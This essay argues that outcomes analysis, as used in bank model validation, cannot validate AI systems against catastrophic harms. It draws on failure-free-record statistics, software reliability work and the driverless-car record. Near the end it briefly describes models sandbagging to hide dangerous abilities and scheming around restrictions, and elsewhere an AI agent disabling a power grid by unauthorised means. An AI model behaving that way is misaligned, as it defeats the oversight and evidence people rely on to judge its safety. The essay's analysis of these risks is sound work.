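# Why outcomes analysis cannot validate AI against harms that must never occur

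## How banks validate models, and which harms are at issue

Model validation is how a bank checks whether its quantitative models perform as expected. One part of it, outcomes analysis, compares a model's predictions with what happened. This suits models of credit risk and trading losses, because borrowers default and markets fall every year and the bank records the results. AI developers and regulators need assurance about a different kind of event, such as a mass-casualty attack that an AI system helped someone carry out. Developers have no records of such events to check predictions against, and they may not let them happen to get the data. It is still unclear how far other evidence, from laboratory tests to expert review, can substitute for that comparison.

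### What a bank model is and how banks check it

Banks use models to estimate, for example, the chance that a borrower will default, the value of a security that seldom trades, or the money a trading desk could lose over the next day. For fifteen years, the standard US guide to checking these models was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve letter that carried it.

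The two agencies defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. Expert judgement may supply the inputs, but the output must be quantitative. Much of the validation method depends on the fact that the error in a number can be measured.

Validation under SR 11-7 has three parts. The first, evaluating conceptual soundness, checks whether the model's design, assumptions and supporting evidence are sound. Reviewers read the documentation, compare the approach with alternative theories and check whether the data resemble the bank's own portfolio. They also vary the inputs, because a model may be unstable if a small change in one input produces a large change in the output. Reviewers can do all of this before the bank uses the model.

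Ongoing monitoring begins when the model goes into use. Staff check whether it still performs as expected as products, clients and markets change. They verify the data feeds and code, and compare the model's estimates with those of other models. They also track overrides, which are cases where a user ignored or reversed the model's output based on their own judgement. Frequent overrides often mean the model needs revision.

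Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what actually happened. Its best-known form is back-testing, which compares forecasts with results from a period that wasn't used to build the model. The results must cover the same interval as the forecasts, so daily forecasts are compared with daily results. Good performance on data the developers held back while building the model does not count as a substitute. For all three parts, the agencies wanted "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by competent, independent people with the standing to get a model changed.

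The Federal Reserve and OCC knew that outcomes are sometimes missing. They told banks that lack the data to validate a model properly before use to document the shortage, report it to users and senior management, and limit the resulting uncertainty with other controls. They were thinking particularly of new models and old models in new applications. For models with long forecast horizons, they suggested using early-warning measures while the data accumulate, though not as a replacement for back-testing. The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), includes restrictions on a model's use among the possible remedies. This advice makes sense when the shortage will ease as the bank gains experience, but it is less useful when gaining that experience would mean letting the harm occur.

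On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps the three parts of validation but describes them more briefly. Outcomes analysis still means comparing outputs with "corresponding real-world outcomes", and the form of the comparison depends on the model's objectives and the available data. The agencies now accept that examining a model's theory to assess its conceptual soundness may be impractical, and that measuring interpretability or comparing the model with others may work better. They also narrowed the definition of a model to complex methods, which excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

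In footnote 3, the part of the guidance that bears most directly on AI, the agencies exclude generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions on their own) because they consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models are still covered. The agencies say a bank's general risk management should determine the controls on anything outside the guidance. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC announced a coming request for information on banks' use of AI, including the excluded kinds, and in November it issued a framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The most developed official account of model validation in US banking therefore does not cover the systems that raise the gravest worries. Its method is still the natural place to start because it sets out plainly what a comparison with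 outcomes requires.

### A back-test that works

At the end of each trading day, a bank uses a model to calculate the next day's value-at-risk, the loss that it should exceed on only 1% of days given the shares, bonds and currencies it holds. If the value-at-risk for Tuesday is $10 million, a $12 million loss that day is an exceedance, while a $4 million loss or a profit is not. The bank repeats this comparison every trading day for a year, about 250 in all, and counts the exceedances.

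If the model is accurate and each day's result is independent of the others, the number of exceedances follows a binomial distribution with 250 trials and a probability of 0.01 on each. A trial is one occasion on which the failure could have happened, in this case one trading day. The expected number of exceedances is 250 × 0.01 = 2.5, and the chance of having none is 0.99 to the power of 250, or 8.1%.

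Supervisors use the count to place the model in one of three traffic-light zones. Zero to four exceedances put it in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone. The scheme was set out in *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) by the Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors that sets standards for the capital banks hold against losses. The committee's current version, *Internal models approach*, keeps the same boundaries and renames yellow as amber.

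Any single pass mark would reject too many accurate models or accept too many inaccurate ones. Failing every model with even one exceedance would reject 91.9% of accurate models, while failing only those with seven or more would accept 37.5% of models that cover just 97% of days instead of the required 99%. That two-point shortfall is substantial because, if trading results follow a normal distribution, the correct loss figure is nearly 25% higher than the one the 97% model produces. The table below groups the probabilities from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* by zone.

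| Zone | Exceedances in 250 days | Chance if the model covers 99% of days, as it should | Chance if it covers 98% | Chance if it covers 97% | Chance if it covers 95% | Capital multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% | 1.50 |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% | 19.0% | 1.70–1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | under 0.1% | 3.0% | 22.1% | 80.5% | 2.00 |

The test is quite weak at detecting small errors. A model that lets through bad days at twice the intended rate, 2% instead of 1%, still lands in the green zone 43.9% of the time. The test is very strong at detecting a model that lets them through at five times the intended rate. The Basel Committee admitted the weakness in 1996 but judged a limited test with clear consequences better than pure discretion.

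The multiplier in the last column scales the capital that the bank must hold against its trading risk, so a poor count raises the capital requirement. In the yellow zone, the 1996 framework puts the burden on the bank to show that its model is sound. In the red zone, the supervisor raises the multiplier automatically and may forbid the model's use. The bank also has to explain every exceedance, and the explanations are often more useful than the count. A trading office abroad may have reported its positions wrongly, or a programmer may have divided by 250 where the formula called for 225. The model may lack detail about some instrument. Or the model may be accurate, and the loss may have fallen on one of the 1% of days when losses are expected to exceed its estimate.

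This test takes a lot for granted. The bank states in advance a loss figure for the next day and the rate at which losses should exceed it, and then gets many comparable trials. To make the trials comparable, the Basel Committee chose a one-day horizon, because a trading bank's holdings change so much over ten days that the result no longer matches the forecast. It also wanted banks to calculate what they would have gained or lost if their positions had stayed unchanged overnight. The test also assumes that days are independent, which can fail in a market crisis, when ten exceedances in a fortnight may all have one cause.

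Failures also happen often enough to be informative, with two or three a year from a good model and more from a bad one. The bank can see them because it calculates its profit and loss every day. Under the Basel Committee's current rules, a day with a missing figure counts as an exceedance, so a bank can't lower its count by losing data. The bank can also absorb these failures. If it loses $12 million against a forecast of $10 million, it has capital set aside for such days and can open the next morning and correct the model.

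### Harms that must never occur

Some harms are so grave or irreversible that even one occurrence is unacceptable. This rules out any plan that relies on such harms to improve a system, such as releasing it, counting the occurrences for a year and recalibrating. If one did occur, investigators would still study it and would probably learn a great deal.

Neither rarity nor size alone puts a harm in this class. If a payments system sends money to the wrong account once in ten million transfers, the bank can log each error, refund the customer and repair the fault, and with enough transfers it can estimate the error rate well. If a bank loses a billion dollars on one bad position, its shareholders' capital exists to absorb such losses, and other banks can add the episode to their loss records.

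Hospitals use a similar-sounding term, "never event", for an error that proper procedure should always prevent, such as operating on the wrong limb or leaving an instrument inside a patient. These errors do happen, and hospitals report them. Health authorities publish counts, and a hospital with several in a year can compare itself with others and change its checklists. "Never" is an aim in this setting, and hospitals pursue it through a form of outcomes analysis.

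Which harms must never occur is a matter of judgement, and the number of deaths does not settle it. An airliner crash can kill several hundred people, yet aviation authorities built much of their safety practice on crash investigations. A contagious pathogen differs in at least one respect, because the damage from its release can spread beyond the people first exposed.

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (California Legislature, 2025), is the first US law on the safety of frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models). The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on such a model, or the model's storage, use or deployment,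 will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion of property damage or loss.

The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of a few specified things. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists several, including expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or crime without meaningful human intervention, and escape from the control of the developer or user. It presents these as alternatives to the casualty and damage figures, but under the statute the casualties or damage must result from one of them.

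The statutory class overlaps with the class of harms that must never occur, but the two are not identical. For example, a cyberattack that destroys $1.1 billion of well-insured property meets the legal test, but it is arguably a very large loss rather than a harm that must never occur. Two cases clearly belong to both classes.

The first harm is a mass-casualty biological attack that a novice carries out with AI help. A person with no laboratory training wants to make and release a pathogen but would fail alone. That person succeeds because a model helps plan the work and correct mistakes. This harm requires a human attacker, and the model's role is to give advice.

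The second harm occurs when an AI agent with access to computer networks disables critical infrastructure, shutting down a regional power grid or water system for long enough that people die. The agent may be following a malicious instruction, or pursuing an ordinary task by means that nobody authorised. Here the agent itself takes the harmful steps, so the risk depends heavily on which systems it can access and who is monitoring it.

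Neither case has the features that made the trading back-test work. A bank's model produces the forecast that the bank later checks. But an AI model produces advice or actions, and the forecast that needs checking is the developer's claim that the harm will not follow, or will follow with at most some tiny probability. If the claim is true, the expected number of exceedances over any practical period is close to zero, and if it is false, the first exceedance is the catastrophe. The AI model's role may also be hard to detect. A blackout is obvious within seconds, though its cause may take weeks to establish. After a biological attack, investigators might identify the pathogen and the attacker without discovering that a chatbot had helped.

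## What a record without failures can prove

A developer can count the occasions on which a catastrophe could have happened and didn't. The result is a failure-free record, a run of trials or a period of time in which nobody observed the harm. Such a record is evidence, and fairly simple mathematics shows how strong it is, but deciding what to count is harder, at least for AI.

### The rule of three

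Suppose that every trial has the same unknown probability p of ending in the harm, and that the trials are independent. The chance of n clean trials in a row is then (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which a clean run this long would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so after n trials with no failures, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure probability is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Even with 20 trials, the rule gives 15%, close to the exact 14%.

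*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) examined published series of keyhole operations to remove the appendix or gall bladder. No series included a major blood-vessel injury that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb. The upper limit on the risk of such an injury still ranged from 0.4% to 12% per operation, depending on the size of the series.

The same calculation applies to an AI model that has answered a million queries without causing harm. The upper limit is 3 harmful answers per million, so at a billion queries a day, the record is compatible with 3,000 harmful answers daily. For an event's yearly rate, the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of years without the event. Showing that an event happens less than once in 1,000 years therefore takes about 3,000 years without it. The public has used AI chatbots widely for about four years.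 If none of them contributed to a mass-casualty attack in that time, the upper limit is 0.75 attacks a year.

The same arithmetic applies to banks, for example to loan portfolios in which nobody has defaulted. In the Basel back-test, a year of 250 trading days without an exceedance gives an upper limit of 1.2% on the exceedance rate, so it can't even rule out the 1% rate the model is meant to have.

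The 95% means that if the true rate were 3/n or higher, a clean record of this length would occur at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being lower than 3/n, and 3/n is not a best estimate of the rate. In an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, none of 167 patients reacted badly to a new contrast agent, a substance that makes organs visible on X-rays. The upper limit is 1.8%, while the known risk from the older agent was 0.15%. A hospital that compared those two numbers would reject the new agent as twelve times more dangerous, even though the 1.8% reflects only how few patients had tried it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) uses such cases to argue that analysts should be candid about everything they know instead of being conservative. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several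 upper limits compounds their pessimism.

### What counts as a trial

The formula takes n as given, but for AI most of the disagreement should be about n. A novice can carry out a biological attack with a model's help only if some novice tries to. A billion requests for lasagne recipes therefore provide almost no evidence about what would happen if someone did try.

Suppose, for illustration, that one query in a hundred million begins a serious attempt to cause mass casualties. A billion queries without a successful attempt then contain ten trials, and the upper limit on the success rate is 26%, not three in a billion. If the developer somehow knew of 50 serious attempts that had all failed, the limit would be about 5.8%. At that rate, if 20 more people tried, there would be a 70% chance that at least one of them succeeded.

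In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini suggested measuring the reliability of flight-control computers per flight, not per hour, because the danger is greatest at take-off and landing. For a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system, they wanted the probability of failure per demand, meaning each time the system is called on to act. If a shutdown system has sat idle for ten years, the lack of failures in that time doesn't show that it works. If an AI agent has worked for a year without ever having access to a power grid's controls, its clean record likewise doesn't show whether it would misuse them.

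They also pointed out that software's reliability can only be defined for a particular environment. The same operating system can be very dependable at one site and much less so at another. Any estimated failure probability therefore needs a reference distribution, the stated population of inputs or situations to which it refers. For a chatbot, "all queries this year" and "all queries from people trying to build a weapon" are both legitimate reference distributions, but only the second is of much use for estimating the risk that the chatbot helps someone build one.

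Attempts also count for less when they aren't independent. Fifty attempts by one person who keeps repeating the same approach are closer to one trial than to 50. The weight of a trial also depends on how likely a failure was to be detected. If investigators would notice the model's part in only half of all successful attacks, 50 attempts with no known failure provide about as much evidence as 25 in which any failure would be noticed.

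### Aircraft software and the next clean stretch

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test flight-control computers. They started from a typical requirement, a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. If failures occur at a constant rate, that means an average of ten billion hours between failures.

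A tester running one copy of software that just met this requirement would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, the wait would still be 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought that budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies. By the rule of three, proving that the software meets the requirement would take about three times as many hours of running without a failure.

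These figures are based on the assumptions that the software is equally likely to fail on every input and that the tests reproduce real operating conditions. They also depend on how often the system receives an input. Butler and Finelli repeated the calculation for slower systems, assuming each test took a tenth of a second.

| Inputs the system receives in use | Expected test time to the first failure |
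|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 a day | 1.32 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

Testers can, in principle, validate a system to extreme levels if it makes few decisions and they can test each one very quickly. Flight controls fail the first condition because they receive about ten inputs a second. Systems that make few decisions tend to take longer over each one, and somebody has to check whether each answer was right. Serious attempts at a biological attack are rare, which helps, but a realistic test of one might take a person weeks.

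Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't make the testing time practical either. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which programmers removed one bug at a time from six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after the programmers removed 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years because it would so rarely cause a failure.

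Their warning about combined safeguards applies at least as much to AI. Suppose engineers write several versions of a program separately and let the versions vote, so that the system fails only when two fail together. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, double failures should occur about once in ten billion hours. But if the same difficult inputs cause more than one version to fail, the true rate might be once in ten million hours. There would still be a 92% chance of seeing no double failure in 100 years of testing, and the engineers might well take this as proof of independence. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicted. An AI developer who multiplies the failure rate of a model's refusals by the failure rate of a separate filter also assumes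 independence.

Littlewood and Strigini asked a more practical question. If software has run for 1,000 hours without failing, how likely is it to run for another 1,000? They took a Bayesian approach, which starts with a prior (a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates) and updates it in the light of the record. For an observer with no idea of the rate, they gave every value equal weight. After t₀ clean hours, the chance of surviving t more is then

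t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Under this prior, a system that has run for some time without failure has only an even chance of running that long again without one, and a 1 in 11 chance of running ten times as long. An observer who wanted even odds of a billion more hours without failure would first need to see a billion. Littlewood and Strigini admitted that the prior is rather unrealistic, since engineers nearly always know something about a system.

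In one example, an observer with prior beliefs about the software needs it to have an even chance of running for a million hours, and a 1,000-hour test produces no failures. To reach 50% after the test, the observer must have given the software a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours before the test began. In another version of the example the starting figure was 49.9%, so in both cases practically all of the confidence came from somewhere other than the test.

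They concluded that better statistics wouldn't help because the evidence was too thin. Regulators had already adapted. Standards for civil aircraft software set no numerical target for software errors and relied on good engineering practice, while under draft British guidance for nuclear plants, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. The British approach is more useful because it forces designers to put other protections around the software.

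### The driverless-car record

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied the rule of three to driverless cars. The American road death rate was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death along the way would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

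Ten years later, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi business, has nearly covered the original distance. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with or without passengers. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance on comparable streets. The published figures imply about three crashes involving serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers.

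This is outcomes analysis, and it works because human drivers have enough serious crashes that a large reduction is easy to detect. Deaths are rarer, and Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on them. It also pools the miles from all its software releases, because splitting them would weaken the statistics, so the record doesn't measure the current software on its own. Waymo uses other methods to decide whether a new release is safe enough, including a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting.

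An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. Over roughly 50 million miles, they had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study* (2026). The researchers couldn't calculate a rate for Waymo's competitors because those companies must report crashes but not mileage, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains. AI developers have a worse version of this problem, because they know how many queries they handle but not how many came from people seriously attempting to do harm.

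### Adding prior confidence

If most of the confidence has to come from outside the record, assessors need a disciplined way to add it. Bishop, Strigini, Zhao and others developed conservative Bayesian inference to do this for safety-critical software. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify those probabilities for a catastrophic failure. But an engineer may be able to defend a single statement, such as 90% confidence that the failure probability is below one in a thousand. Conservative Bayesian inference considers every prior consistent with that statement and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) describes the method in plain terms, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies it to the question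 Kalra and Paddock asked about driverless cars.

Here is a small example for AI. An assessor wants to claim that serious attempts at some harm succeed at most 1% of the time, and is already 90% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.1%. The worst prior puts that 90% at exactly 0.1%, the highest rate the statement allows. It puts the other 10% just above 1%, where the claim is false but a clean record is still fairly likely. After n clean attempts, the odds in favour of the claim are

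9 × (0.999 / 0.99)^n

These odds reach 19 to 1, or 95% confidence, after 83 clean attempts, compared with 299 under the classical calculation behind the rule of three. The first number falls quickly as prior confidence rises.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 0.1% | Clean attempts needed for 95% confidence that it is at most 1% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |
| 95% | 0 |

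In the last row the assessor needs no tests, because the prior already contains the conclusion. For tests to raise confidence, the prior must also set a stricter limit on the rate than the claim does. An assessor who is 90% confident only that the rate is at most 1% will still be 90% confident of that after any number of clean attempts, because in the worst case the true rate is either exactly 1% or slightly above it, and the assessor can't distinguish the two from any record.

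The proportional saving is about the same for much rarer harms. If the claim is that at most one attempt in a million succeeds, and the assessor is already 90% confident that the rate is no higher than one in ten million, the method requires about 830,000 serious attempts without a success instead of three million, but even 830,000 is more than anyone will ever have.

Prior confidence that the harm is impossible supports a stronger prediction. Let θ be the assessor's prior probability that p is exactly zero, perhaps because the model lacks some ability that the harm requires. After a clean record of any length, the chance of another equally long clean stretch is at least 2√θ / (1 + √θ). This minimum is 83% when θ is 50% and 97% when θ is 90%, compared with the even odds of Littlewood and Strigini's ignorant observer. However long the future stretch, the chance that it stays clean never drops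 below θ. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives worst-case chances of future failure-free operation for a wider range of starting beliefs.

The main question is therefore where the prior comes from. Littlewood and Strigini examined the usual sources for software and found them all limited. One is a good track record with similar products. If a development method has met its target n times out of n, and the assessor began with no opinion of it, the chance that it will do so again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92% after ten successes. Even this is generous, because confirming that each of the ten earlier products met the target would have taken an impossibly long test, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are. Mathematical proof can help with small, well-understood programs, but it applies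 to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may be wrong.

The calculations above treat trials as independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when assessors allow for possible correlation between successive runs, a growing record without failures can eventually lower their worst-case confidence. A long string of successes may mean that the software is reliable, or only that the runs resemble one another. The record itself may also be uncertain. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) considers assessors who have seen failures but aren't sure which kinds they were. The safe course is to calculate the confidence under every possibility and use the lowest figure. In one of the paper's cases, that figure stays at zero however many correct results the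 software produces.

### What a clean record can refute

A clean record can still be very strong evidence against high estimates of risk. If a critic were right that one serious attempt in ten would succeed, the chance of 50 failed attempts in a row would be about 0.5%. A single day of heavy use without a disaster would be enough to reject a prediction that one ordinary query in a thousand would end in one.

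A record without failures can also be evidence against a forecast. Suppose one expert expects an AI-enabled catastrophe once a year on average, and another expects one every 100 years. The chance of three years without a catastrophe is 5% if the first expert is right and 97% if the second is, which makes such a record almost 20 times as likely under the second forecast. People who made the first forecast should change their minds, provided that a catastrophe would have come to light and been recognisable as AI-enabled.

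A third expert might expect one catastrophe every 10,000 years. On that view, three years without a catastrophe were 99.97% likely, so the record favours the third expert's forecast over the second's by a factor of only 1.03. For a harm that could kill thousands of people, whether a developer should release the model may depend on which of those two forecasts is right.

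## Why a longer record would not close the gap

Suppose that a developer simply waits. If four clean years prove little, forty ought to prove more, and people send more queries every month. The argument that waiting won't help has five premises:

1. Checking a claim against outcomes takes either some failures or a large number of relevant trials.
2. For a harm that must never occur, the first failure is the very event that everyone wants to prevent.
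3. Models, tools, users and safeguards change within months, so most of the record comes from systems no longer in use.
4. People who misuse models adapt to what they learn, so past attempts are not a random sample of future ones.
5. Copies of one model share its faults, so failures may come together.

### Testing the premises

The arithmetic of clean records implies that validating a system from outcomes alone requires failures or relevant trials. Engineers can still rightly trust many things that have never failed, because they know how those things work. This doesn't contradict the requirement, since their confidence comes mostly from that knowledge and only slightly from the record, as in Littlewood and Strigini's examples.

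*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a review of twelve AI companies' safety policies, supports the point about the first failure. Older industries learned safety gradually from accidents, and the review warns that irreversible or global harms would eliminate that feedback. This is an overstatement for most of the harms at issue, since investigators would still learn from an attack. But developers cannot include a real attack in a test plan, and a single successful attack would give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If one in 50 serious attempts succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for that rate would run from 0.05% to 10.6%.

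Replacing models limits how much evidence can build up about any one of them. Suppose that 50 people a year make a serious attempt at some harm and that the developer replaces its model every six months. Each model then faces about 25 attempts, so the upper limit for the model in use never falls below 11%, however many years pass without harm. Successive models do have a lot in common, and Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases. Pooling is reasonable when a new release does the same job and engineers have grounds for thinking it no worse. But a new AI model is usually more capable than the last one, and the added ability may be just what earlier attackers lacked. Freezing the model wouldn't solve the problem either. Stelling and colleagues point out that the threat can grow while the model stays the same, for example through new attack methods or better scaffolding (the software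 that gives a model tools and lets it work through long tasks). How much a new model weakens the old record therefore depends on what changed, and earlier attempts still count only if the developer can show that the new model is no more able to do harm and no less well guarded.

Adaptation by misusers is harder to assess. The formula behind the rule of three assumes that the 51st attempt has the same chance of success as each of the first 50. If somebody publishes a way around a model's refusals, though, the 51st attacker has an advantage that the first 50 lacked. Developers adapt too, closing accounts and blocking the methods used in the failed attempts they see, which are only some of the total. People planning mass murder are also few and may seldom share what they learn. The next attempt could therefore be less likely to succeed than the record suggests. Adaptation changes the success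 rate over time, but we can't infer from this alone whether the rate rises or falls.

It also doesn't apply to an AI agent that shuts down a power grid during an ordinary task, because no human adversary is involved. The comparable worry in that case is about the model itself. Stelling and colleagues mention sandbagging, in which a model conceals a dangerous ability, and scheming, in which it works around the restrictions on its use. In either case, its past behaviour would be a bad guide to its future behaviour.

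Shared faults can make a record look much better than it should. For example, 1,000 copies of an agent might each have a 0.1% chance of causing a serious failure in a given year.

| | Copies fail independently | All copies fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a year without failures | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of ten years without failures | 0.005% | 99% |

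The average is the same in both columns, but in the right-hand one a decade without failures is almost certain, and the bad year brings 1,000 failures at once. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) describes the 2008 financial crisis in similar terms. Data from the 1980s onwards were so calm that the period became known as "the great moderation", and people who relied on those data missed how dependent financial firms had become on one another.

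Real copies fall between the two columns, since they work in different places on different inputs. One advantage of a shared fault is that the developer can repair every copy with a single update, provided somebody notices the first failure in time. Clustering makes little difference for a biological attack, because a single success is already the catastrophe, but it matters far more for an agent that several electricity companies use.

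For both of these harms, then, validation still needs relevant trials, and we still must not use a catastrophe as one of them. At very low probabilities, those two premises are enough to rule out validation by outcomes. The other three are reasons to doubt that waiting would help, and their strength varies by case. I think the strongest is the turnover of models, because it stops the relevant record from growing at all.

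### Harms that would leave no observers

Extinction adds another difficulty, because nobody could ever hold a record that included it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that history therefore understates the risk of catastrophes that people are unlikely to survive. Let P be the chance that a catastrophe strikes during some past period, and Q the chance that humanity survives it. Given that people are here to ask, the probability that the catastrophe happened is

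PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, the result is 9%. Survivors who estimated the risk from their own past would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5, and the error grows without limit as Q approaches zero.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas has replied that the argument for this effect is largely mistaken. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an online essay, makes a similar case. Survivors do tend to have unusually quiet histories, but their survival is also evidence that the risk is low, and the two corrections cancel out. The essay's example is Russian roulette with two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player picks a gun at random, pulls the trigger and lives. Surviving is evidence that the player picked the safer gun, which is a reason to keep it for the second round. A player who plans to keep the same gun has about an even chance of surviving both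 rounds, compared with about 1 chance in 1,000 for one who plans to swap.

That example is hard to answer. The essay grants that the shadow returns if there are many inhabited planets and people compare themselves only with observers at the same stage of history, but it calls that choice arbitrary.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, tried to avoid the bias by using the ages of planets. They calculated from the Earth's relatively late formation that natural catastrophes destroy or sterilise a planet like ours at most once in a billion years. Kent (2005), in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, objected that if such catastrophes strike at a constant rate, a planet's chance of lasting a given time doesn't depend on when it formed, so the Earth's age can't be used to estimate the rate.

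The dispute hardly matters for most AI harms. A biological attack that killed a million people would leave 99.99% of humanity alive, so Q would be close to 1 and the correction negligible. For extinction, even if the critics are right, a few years of survival add only a few event-free years to the record. Geology cannot extend the record either because, as Ćirković and colleagues accept, deep history provides little information about most human-made hazards.

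### What "never" can mean

No evidence can show that the probability of a harm is exactly zero. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why with a short formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report supplies only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that this chance is one in a billion, that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is one in a thousand. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Even if the report had concluded that catastrophe was impossible, the chance that its argument is flawed would still leave a risk of one in a million.

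The chance that the report is flawed is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. A second, independent argument for safety would reduce this problem but not remove it.

People can therefore apply a rule that a harm must never occur only by banning the activity or by agreeing on a probability of harm they will tolerate. Physicists have faced this choice before. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) recounts a published interview in which Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project, reportedly said he would have stopped the first tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million. Hans Bethe, who worked on the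 calculations, later suggested that Compton had made the number up.

The question arose again when a new particle collider at Brookhaven, a US laboratory, raised fears of a hypothetical particle that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists derived an upper limit of 2 in 100 million on the risk over ten years and called this limit safe and stringent. Kent multiplied the limit by the world's population of six billion and got an upper limit of 120 expected deaths. A second group first described a limit of roughly 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew that description after Kent criticized it.

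These were upper limits, not estimates, and both groups also had strong theoretical reasons to think the disaster impossible. Kent objected that nobody had decided beforehand how low the limit needed to be. Kent used policy on radiation hazards as a comparison and put the tolerable risk at about one in a million billion per year, even without giving any weight to future generations.

### The case for a ban

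Taleb and colleagues would not set a tolerable probability for total, irreversible ruin. Under their precautionary principle, anyone who proposes an action with a suspected risk of severe, widespread harm must show with near-certainty that it is safe. One main reason is that small risks accumulate. A 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin may look acceptable for a single exposure, but after 10,000 exposures the chance of ruin is 63%. The other is that ruin lasts forever, so they treat the harm as infinite, and any chance of it above zero outweighs every finite benefit.

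The first reason depends on the risk per exposure staying about the same. If each exposure carried half the risk of the one before, starting at 1 in 10,000, the total risk would never exceed 1 in 5,000. A developer might achieve a decline like this by improving its safeguards faster than its models become dangerous, but it would have to show that it had done so.

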